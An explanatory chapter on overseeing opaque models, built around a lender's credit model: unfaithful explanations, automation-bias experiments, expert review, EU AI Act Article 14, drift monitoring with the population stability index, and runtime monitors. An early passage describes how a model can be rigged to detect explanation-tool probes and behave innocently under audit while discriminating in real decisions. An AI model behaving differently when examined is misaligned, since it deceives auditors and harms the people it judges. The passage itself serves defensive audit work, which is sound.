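An explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it does not describe what the model did. This is hard to detect because a method can pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others. An explanation can also be accurate but leave out what matters. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found, but does not help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next.

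Explanations can also be unstable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to the input can produce very different explanations, and that tools that alter inputs are more prone to this than tools that use the model's gradients. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different results. The lender can test for this by running the tool ten times, although stable results would not show that the ranking is right. If debt comes first in five runs and seventh in the others, the lender cannot rely on the ranking.

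A model can be deliberately built so that explanation tools describe it wrongly. SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial applicants, many of whom look unlike real ones. A dishonest lender could add a component that recognises artificial applicants and scores them by a harmless rule, which the tool would then describe, while the model penalises real applicants for their postcode. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on both tools in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). An auditor who suspects this should examine decisions on real applicants, for instance by comparing refusal rates between postcodes for people with similar finances.

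Hall and colleagues cite research showing that publishing explanations can also make it easier for attackers to extract sensitive training data.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts too much

An accurate explanation is useful only if people read it properly. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of whether data scientists do so. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise for 11 others at a large technology company. The exercise used a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six participants received charts from a GAM, and five received SHAP charts for an opaque model of similar accuracy.

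For one of the problems, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The charts then showed a spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant said the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

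Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with labels rearranged to make the least important inputs appear the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they did not voice suspicions more often or rate it less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready. For any type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately explain what the score meant, and about half did not understand it at all.

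People with more machine-learning experience were more cautious about using the model. Participants given GAM charts read them more accurately than participants given SHAP charts read theirs, and were more sceptical when the labels were wrong. This supports using a readable model where one is accurate enough, but about half of the over-trust results concern GAMs, not SHAP.

The study had no group that worked without explanations, so it cannot show whether the charts made people worse at finding problems. It does show that data scientists can look at a fault shown in a chart and explain it away, which is a form of automation bias.

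### Following up an explanation

Explanation tools have still helped people find faults. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company that analysed drivers' faces and trained one model to detect raised cheeks. Its engineers used heatmaps to find that the model was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could check the heatmaps for a single video but found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames, so they could miss a fault that affects only a few videos.

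Hall and colleagues used Shapley values, together with a comparison of predictions and outcomes, to show that a model of credit-card defaults relied too much on each customer's latest repayment status. The Shapley values showed that the model relied heavily on this status, which could have been sensible, since people who have just missed a payment are more likely to default. But the comparison showed that the model often missed defaults by people who had recently paid on time, and often predicted defaults by late payers who went on to pay.

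A third company used importance scores to decide which words to change first when testing a model that classified forum posts as positive or negative. Its staff wanted to find the fewest words they had to change to reverse the result, so they started with the highest-scoring ones. They ran the model on every changed post, so a misleading score only wasted some time.

The lender can use SHAP in the same way. If income contributes more than expected to the scores of one broker's customers, staff can repeat the £40 test on those customers' round incomes. The result does not depend on SHAP being right. Before telling a refused applicant that a smaller debt would have changed the decision, staff can check by rerunning the application with the smaller debt.

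An explanation that shows nothing wrong is much weaker evidence than one that shows a problem. Even if SHAP gives postcode a contribution of zero, the model may still use a proxy for postcode, or it may treat the artificial applicants SHAP creates differently from real ones. A supervisor who wants to know whether the model discriminates should ask for its decisions and error rates by group, and use the SHAP chart to help choose which inputs to test.

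## Expert judgement on models and on their outputs

A lender can use SHAP to find that income contributes more than usual to the scores of one broker's customers, but someone who knows lending has to judge whether that makes sense. Experts review a model as a whole before it goes into use and recommend changes or limits. Once it is in use, a person may also review individual outputs, such as the refusal of one loan. A credit specialist might spend three weeks reviewing the model with all the test results, while a loan officer might have ten minutes for each application.

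### Reviewing the model before use

The experts can begin by asking what each input measures in practice and why it should affect the outcome. An experienced loan officer might tell the developers that years at the same address mean little for soldiers, who move whenever the army posts them elsewhere. The officer might also know of relevant facts that are missing from the data, such as the planned closure of a large local employer.

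Next, the experts judge whether the model behaves plausibly. They cannot read an opaque model, so they look at test results, such as how the risk score changes when debt rises. They should write down what they expect before they see the results, because people easily find a reason for a pattern afterwards. Some data scientists did this with faults in the charts that explanation tools produced. If three loan officers predict the direction of 20 effects and the tests contradict them on four, the developers have four results to investigate.

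Experts can also suggest failures that nobody has tested for. An organisation can ask them to imagine that the model has failed badly a year after launch and to write down what went wrong. One expert might describe a broker who has learned which answers get applications approved, and another a benefit cut that reduces many borrowers' incomes. The testers can turn both into stress tests. Finally, the experts recommend limits on the model's use, such as not letting it decide on applicants with less than a year of credit history.

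Such a review does little good if the developers can ignore it. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies therefore recommend effective challenge from a model's development through to monitoring. This requires reviewers with enough expertise to find weaknesses, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the model changed. Few people have all three, because those who know a model best usually built it and an outsider may have no influence over the launch date. The agencies warn of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models, but they consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation.

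The lender can check whether challenge is effective by recording each objection and its outcome. If reviewers raised 30 objections in a year and none led to a change in the data, the tests or the permitted uses, either the objections were weak or the reviewers lack influence. The reviewers should question the developers' choices as well as the model's behaviour. For example, the developers may define default as a payment 90 days late, but a collections manager may know that many such borrowers catch up within a month.

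Many companies probably fall short of this. Deng and colleagues find that AI teams have begun to consult domain experts, but that friction often hinders these consultations. They also find that staff often lack the training and organisational support to do responsible-AI work well.

### Getting numbers from experts

Sometimes an organisation needs a number that it cannot calculate from its data. The lender, for example, has to judge whether *p*, the yearly probability of a costly hidden fault in its opaque model, is below the break-even figure of 12.5%. Structured elicitation is a procedure for getting such estimates from several experts without letting the most senior or talkative one dominate.

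Organisations can collect expert estimates using a procedure roughly like the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The organiser first defines the event precisely enough that everyone could later agree whether it had happened. All the experts receive the same evidence, and each gives an estimate and a range without consulting the others. The organiser then shows the group all the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts revise their estimates.

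Suppose five experts put *p* at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 30%. The median is 5% but the mean is 9.8%, mostly because of the 30% estimate. Before combining the answers, the organiser should ask that expert for their reasons. They may have seen a similar model fail at another bank, in which case the others may want to raise their estimates. The mean is only slightly below the break-even probability of 12.5%. With the circuit breaker and tighter loan limits, which raised the break-even probability to 40%, the opaque model would be the better choice even if *p* were 30%.

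Experts can be confidently wrong, so the organiser should test them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that also asks experts questions whose answers only the organiser knows, and gives more weight to those who do well. For example, an expert might give ranges for ten past default rates, each with a 90% chance of containing the true figure. About nine of the ten should contain it. If only five do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 600 times. A good score is less conclusive, because someone who knows past default rates may have no special insight into a fault that has never occurred.

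Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the Federal Reserve suggests assessing that judgement by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. If a lender's experts estimated that 4% of customers for a new type of loan would default, and 7% did, the lender should revisit their assumptions. A single forecast of a rare event is much harder to check, because an estimate of 5% is compatible with the event happening or not. The lender would need many forecasts to check, for example, whether about four of the 40 events to which an expert gave a probability of 10% happened.

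### Reviewing individual outputs

The lender could have a loan officer approve every decision, review only the cases that the model or a fixed rule refers, or check a sample afterwards. If it receives 100,000 applications a year and each employee works 1,600 hours, the costs might be as follows:

| Design | Cases reviewed per year | Time per case | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 100,000 | 10 minutes | About 10 |
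| Review referred cases | 10,000 | 20 minutes | About 2 |
| Sample afterwards | 1,000 | 30 minutes | About a third of one |

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes the most demanding design for human oversight of bank loans. A loan officer or risk manager reviews the model's recommendations, considers exceptional circumstances such as a recent job change, and makes the final decision. This person can also pause the model if it turns out to be systematically biased. But a lender that wants to save money may cut the review from ten minutes to two, which is hardly enough time to read the application.

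Referral saves time, but the reviewer never sees the model's high-confidence errors unless a rule refers them. Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is too late to stop a bad loan, though the lender can still reverse a wrong refusal. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 errors, perhaps enough to show that they often involve the same kind of applicant.

Whatever the design, the reviewer needs information that the model did not have. A loan officer who sees only the application and the score can do little more than repeat the model's task, probably less accurately. An officer who also has payslips and time to phone the applicant may discover that the income on the form is wrong.

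Reviewers also need to know that they may overrule the model, and that doing so won't harm their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a target for the number of cases processed can penalise reviewers for overruling the model. It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the model is known to be wrong, and showing them the model's confidence and limits when they make each decision. Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a model. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when correcting it took extra effort.

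### The duty under Article 14

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to *Article 14* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it.

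The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Under the article, they should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

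Article 14 covers the oversight that providers must make possible. It does not require a person to approve every decision or set a minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 of the model's decisions, 20 of which are wrong. The officer catches 40% of the errors, which is eight, and misses 12. But the officer also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, which creates about 29 new errors. The total afterwards is

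12 + 0.03 × 980 ≈ 41.

The review has doubled the number of errors, although the officer left 97% of the correct decisions alone. Only about one in five of the officer's changes was an improvement.

Let *e* be the model's error rate on the cases under review, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

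c × e > w × (1 − e).

With *c* at 40% and *w* at 3%, the officer's review reduces errors only if the model's error rate is above about 7%. The overall rate is only 2%, so this officer should not review everything. But the model is wrong about 40% of newly self-employed applicants, so reviewing those would help a lot. The officer could also help if the lender had a good way to pick out likely errors for review. If 100 of the 1,000 cases went to review and they included 12 of the 20 errors, the officer would correct about five and add fewer than three, leaving about 18 errors. This assumes that the officer does as well on referred cases as on others, though referred cases are probably harder than average.

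A count of errors doesn't show how much each one costs. Suppose the eight errors that the officer caught were bad loans that would have cost the lender £10,000 each, and the 29 new ones were refusals of good customers that cost it £1,000 each in lost interest. The lender would still gain about £50,000, but the refused customers would be worse off.

The lender can estimate *c* and *w* by mixing old applications whose outcomes are known into the officer's work. If the officer catches 20 of 50 old errors, the true rate is probably between 27% and 55%. Real overrides are harder to score, because the lender sees how a loan turns out only if the officer approves it.

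### Experiments on automation bias

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the right category this often:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
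|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start also won the radiologists' trust. In a hospital, they might have stopped trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

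*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans, found no such effect among the most experienced readers. On some scans, the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

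*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The researchers therefore put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). This figure understates how often experts gave way when the advice was wrong, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right or agreed with the expert.

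The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A ten-second limit did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their mean error was 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the limit.

If wrong advice misleads people, a system could withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong and leave the case to a person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed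 a message that the model deferred to the clinician. On the conditions for which they judged a prediction potentially harmful, the results were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it was not. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before were as accurate as without AI, but the study was too small to test properly whether experience made a difference. A real system would also be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold, because the researchers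 found the wrong ones using known diagnoses, which a real system would not have. The lender should therefore test its loan officers on the cases the model refers to them, since they may decide these differently than they would without a model.

### Whether people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a loan.

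The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

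*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates this work to cover newer technology, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

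These results suggest that if the lender's model is more accurate than its loan officers, having the officers review every decision will probably make the decisions worse on average. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The lender could let officers verify incomes and leave the risk score to the model. However, the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too, so this approach is promising but unproven.

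### Correct outputs that look wrong

Reviewers question outputs that look wrong, so they can reject correct outputs and miss errors that look right. In the mammography experiment, radiologists rated about a fifth of the images wrongly even when the suggestion was correct, so they must have rejected some good advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the suggestions were right.

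Suppose the model is right 98% of the time, the loan officer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 116 of every 1,000 cases, and the model will be right in 98 of those. If the officer overturned every decision that looked wrong, most of those changes would be mistakes. In two other cases both would be wrong in the same way, so the officer would see no reason to object. Such cases would be more common if the model and the officer shared a bias. For example, if both had learned from the lender's past decisions to mark down people who change jobs often, the officer would take the model's unjustified refusals as a sign that it was working well.

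A reviewer needs more evidence than surprise to tell a discovery from a fault. The doctors in the pneumonia project could judge the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. The lender could require evidence for each override, such as a payslip that contradicts the application. Officers could also decide some cases before they see the model's answer, to catch wrong outputs that look right.

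### Who takes the blame

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that most people cannot provide the oversight that governments expect of them. He examined 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the algorithm and do not rely on it too much. Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often depart from risk scores, but many do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Studies have also found that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system, which casts doubt on whether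 overseers will remain aware of it, as Article 14 intends.

Green also objects that oversight rules move the blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the people who operate it. If the lender's officer misses 12 of 20 errors, the officer will be on record as having approved all 12, despite choosing neither the model nor the time limit. Managers and suppliers can also point to the officer as proof that the system is safe. Green thinks that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. In Green's view, if an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be trustworthy, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

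Some evidence is less discouraging for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little stake in the task. Where experts did work similar to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The mammography results are an exception, since radiologists showed the bias on a familiar task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise AI agents, notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks.

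Expert review has also worked in conditions close to practice. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a risk-scoring tool. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a language model's responses. They caught most of these statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had the model's help.

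Better tools can help reviewers too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a debt claim meets the legal requirements for a judgment when the debtor has not responded. The assistant supplied citations so that reviewers could check its answers. With its help, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, the time they spent on each requirement fell by over 25%, and errors about the balance owed fell by 62%. But these reviewers were checking facts against documents, and a loan officer has no document that shows whether an applicant will repay.

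An organisation can also use more than one reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a system that transcribes what applicants say and then evaluates them, and that may transcribe some applicants less accurately than others. The person handling a case can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently. A second group, responsible for the system as a whole, can warn the others or switch the evaluation off, and a third can do the same and propose ways to make it fairer. The lender could divide the work similarly. An officer who sees one newly self-employed applicant a week is unlikely to notice that the model misjudges 40% of such applicants, but a team that sees all the officers' overrides might.

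## Monitoring after deployment

A lender can learn from its loan officers' overrides only if it records and studies them. The Federal Reserve describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. The owner of an opaque model depends heavily on this monitoring, because nobody can tell from the model's parameters which changes will make it fail.

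### The monitoring loop

The lender starts by recording each application exactly as the model received it, along with the score, the decision, the model's version and any override. Staff who want to rerun an odd case a year later can't rely on the customer's current record, because it may have changed. These logs are also enough for most monitoring. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, point out that a monitoring tool can read the logs without running the model, so a lender can monitor a model whose supplier keeps the code secret.

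The lender's staff choose a reference period, such as the years that supplied the training data, and compare each month's inputs and scores with those from that period. As loans are repaid or go bad, they compare the predicted default rates with the actual ones, overall and for groups such as the newly self-employed. When a measure passes a limit they set beforehand, the monitoring system raises an alarm and someone investigates. The lender may then leave the model alone, adjust it, restrict its use or withdraw it.

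Organisations can track some useful measures without knowing outcomes. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, recommends that hospitals also track how many alerts a model raises, how often staff override it and whether the pattern of missing data changes. If loan officers overrule 3% of a model's decisions in March and 9% in April, the lender has a reason to investigate long before it knows which of those loans will default.

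### Changed inputs and changed relations

Models can become less accurate through drift, which takes two forms. In data drift, the inputs change. For example, a lender's new website might attract younger applicants with lower incomes. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. After interest rates rise, people with the same income and debts as before may default more often.

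Data drift shows up in the application forms straight away, but it may do no harm. If the training data contained many young borrowers on low incomes, the model may judge the new applicants as accurately as it judged the old ones. Concept drift makes the model's predictions wrong, and the lender can confirm it only from outcomes.

Faulty data can look like drift. Ordinary software often stops when an input is in the wrong format, but Shergadwala and colleagues note that a machine-learning model may keep making predictions from corrupted data, such as a measurement that has changed from feet to yards. If a credit agency began reporting debts in thousands of pounds, the lender's model would treat a debt of £20,000 as £20 and approve the applicant.

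### The population stability index

Banks most often measure data drift with the population stability index, or PSI, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Staff divide an input into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band with its share in the reference period:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

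Here aᵢ is the actual share in band *i* now, eᵢ is the expected share from the reference period, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of the lender's applicants used to earn less than £30,000, and 70% do now:

| Income band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £30,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| £30,000 or more | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |

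The products add up to about 0.17. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another.

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and more than 0.25 means a substantial one. The lender's index of 0.17 would therefore count as a small change, although the lower band has grown by two-fifths.

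These thresholds are rules of thumb that don't adjust for the number of applicants or bands, both of which affect how large the index becomes by chance. If nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (*k* − 1)/*m* for *k* bands and *m* applicants. The lender receives about 8,300 applications a month, so with ten income bands this average is about 0.001. But only about 83 of those applicants are newly self-employed, and for them the average is about 0.11. Staff who applied the 0.1 threshold to this group would get an alarm in about half of all months even if nothing had changed.

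Chance can also affect whether an index near a threshold falls above or below it. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change designed to give an index of about 0.25. The index came out below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated samples, so a bank following the 0.25 rule would not have called the change substantial in those cases.

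The lender can instead calculate its own limit. It draws thousands of random samples of 83 applicants from the reference shares, calculates the index for each, and finds the value that only 5% of the samples exceed. This works for small groups, but in large ones it makes trivial changes look important. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe 100,000 clients whose split between men and women moves from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. Under a standard test, chance would produce a difference this large only 0.15% of the time, but they expect most practitioners to consider the split stable.

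The lender also has to decide how large a change would matter. One measure in the review takes the largest relative change in any band, which is 40% in the income example, and compares it with a limit that the firm sets lower for its more important models. This measure can make a small shift look large, because a band that grows from 1% to 1.5% of applicants has changed by 50%. Du Pisanie and colleagues also propose adding up the smaller of the old and new shares in each band. In the income example that gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which staff can explain to a manager as an 80% overlap in income between old and new applicants.

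The index also depends on the choice of bands. If everyone in the lower band went from earning £28,000 to earning £15,000, the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero. The paper therefore advises checking the original figures as well as the bands. The reference period should also stay fixed. If the lower band's share grew from 50% to 70% by one percentage point a month, and staff compared each month with the one before, the index would never rise above about 0.0005.

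### When default rates double and the index stays at zero

Even a well-chosen index measures only the inputs. Suppose 3% of borrowers in the lower income band default, and 1% in the upper band. A recession then doubles both rates, to 6% and 2%, while half of the applicants still come from each band. Both terms of the index are (0.5 − 0.5) × ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the index does not detect the change.

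If the lender makes 60,000 loans a year, split evenly between the bands, the average default rate rises from 2% to 4%, adding 1,200 defaults that cost £6 million at £5,000 each. The model's scores would not change either, because its inputs would be the same. One practitioner whom Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed used changes in a model's predictions as a stand-in for its performance. That method would not have detected the recession either.

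Changes in different inputs can also offset each other. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that if one input moves applicants towards higher risk and another moves them towards lower risk, the average predicted risk may hardly change. An analyst who watches only the average would then wrongly conclude that the applicant pool has not changed. Staff should therefore check each important input separately.

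### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The effect of the recession would eventually appear in the default records, but the lender may have to wait a year to see it. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a business takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over 12 months, and can check only at the end whether about five defaulted. Such a small group would provide little evidence of whether the model was accurate, since eight or more customers would default about 13% of the time even if the model were right. The lender makes 5,000 loans a month, so it would have enough data, but it would make another 60,000 loans before one month's results were complete.

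An earlier sign would help, such as the share of borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. If that share doubles, staff can tighten the lending limits while they wait for the full results. But some people miss a first payment because they forgot to set up the payment, so the lender should use old loans to check how well early missed payments predict default.

The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the model became too strict, it would turn away good customers, and the default rate among the remaining borrowers would probably fall. A manager who looked only at defaults would think the model had improved. Staff should read the default rate together with the approval rate and the results from the random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally refuse.

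Acting on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it. For example, a hospital's model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those deteriorations, the records will show that only ten patients deteriorated, and the model will appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. This apparent drop in accuracy could trigger a monitoring alarm, even though it resulted from successful treatment.

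If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the new version could learn to rate the flagged patients as safe. This would repeat the asthma error, but with the model's own warnings as the cause. The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as live alerts may have done in the sepsis validation. A lender that charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky may push some of them into default, which makes the model's predictions come true.

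A hospital can reduce this problem by recording what staff did after each alert, and by running the model before launch with its alerts hidden, which gives a comparison period the alerts have not influenced. After launch, it could hide the alerts for a random group of patients, but doctors may reasonably refuse to withhold warnings they believe in. Without such a group, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients, and the estimate may be wrong.

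### Alarm fatigue and the search for a cause

Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners who had worked with models in fields such as finance, healthcare, hiring and retail. All regarded data drift and model performance as part of monitoring. Five stressed fairness, bias and keeping track of model versions, and several said clients monitored fairness mainly because of regulation.

The interviewees worried about false alarms. One described an app that people used more at weekends and asked how a monitoring system could tell this regular pattern from a real change. Another said they would be angry if someone woke them at midnight about drift that did not exist. People who get many false alarms may stop reading alarms carefully and miss a real one.

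If the lender tests 30 inputs every week at the usual 5% significance level, it will get about 78 false alarms a year, which will take 39 working days to investigate at half a day each. Staff can reduce the number by comparing December with the previous December and by ignoring changes too small to matter. They can also wait to investigate until an alarm repeats the following week, though this delays their response to a real fault.

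An alarm triggered by a real change in the data doesn't show what caused the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that rates people as high-risk if they have had more than two credit enquiries in two months. A new credit provider enters the market and checks everyone for marketing purposes, adding one enquiry to each person's record. The monitoring index rises and the model rates many people as riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

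The lender's shift from 50/50 to 70/30 could have several causes, which need different responses:

| Possible cause | What staff could check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An advertising campaign attracted poorer applicants | Whether the change is limited to people who saw the campaign | Test the model on similar past applicants |
| A new form asks for income after tax | Whether incomes fell on the day the form changed | Correct the input and review recent refusals |
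| A recession reduced incomes | Whether existing customers' incomes fell too | Tighten limits and watch early missed payments |

With an opaque model, staff may find the input that changed and still not know how much it affected the decisions. They can find out by rerunning the applications with corrected values. For example, a lender's model might start receiving after-tax incomes instead of pre-tax ones. If 300 of 5,000 refusals become approvals when the lender reruns them with pre-tax incomes, it can contact those 300 applicants.

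The interviewees wanted a monitoring system to give people information they could act on, rather than retrain the model automatically. The example of the new form supports this preference, because automatic retraining would have mixed pre-tax and after-tax incomes in the same column.

The Federal Reserve mentions several responses when a model no longer performs as expected. The lender could start with an overlay, a correction that staff apply to the model's output, such as adding two percentage points to every predicted default rate. It could also recalibrate the model by changing how the model converts scores into probabilities. Recalibration would be enough in the recession example, where default rates doubled in both bands and the model still ranked borrowers correctly. If the upper band had become the riskier one, the ranking would be wrong and the lender would have to redevelop the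 model. Meanwhile, it could stop using the model for the affected applicants. The Federal Reserve suggests having procedures for such problems before and after a model is approved, which spares staff from inventing them during an emergency.

The interview study shows what some practitioners want, but not whether monitoring works. Two of its three authors worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and the interviewees built or needed such tools. Nobody counted the tools' false alarms or the faults they missed.

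### Runtime monitors, fallbacks and circuit breakers

Some systems, such as a car that has to recognise pedestrians, need faster monitoring than a monthly report. A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs while the model is working, and can raise an alarm or switch to another system. Heyn and colleagues mention monitors in the research literature that check explicit rules, look for unusual inputs or outputs, or look for unusual patterns of activity inside a neural network. The last kind requires access to the network. Developers of language models can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

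To write a rule, someone has to know in advance which inputs cannot be right. A lender, for example, could reject any application in which the years of work experience exceed the applicant's age minus 16. This would catch a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience, which separate checks on age and experience would miss because each number is plausible on its own.

To detect unfamiliar inputs more generally, a monitor can measure how far each application is from the nearest examples in the training data and flag those beyond a set distance. This requires a reliable record of the training data. If the lender sets the distance so that the monitor flags 1% of ordinary applications, it will get about 1,000 false alarms a year. If another 100 applications are unfamiliar and the monitor catches 80 of them, only about 7% of its alarms will be justified. The lender's staff could still review all 1,080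 or so flagged applications. At the same 1% rate, a monitor checking a car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can flag cases the model handles correctly and miss errors on familiar ones. For example, the training data contained some newly self-employed applicants, so a monitor might classify most of them as familiar even though the model misjudges 40% of them.

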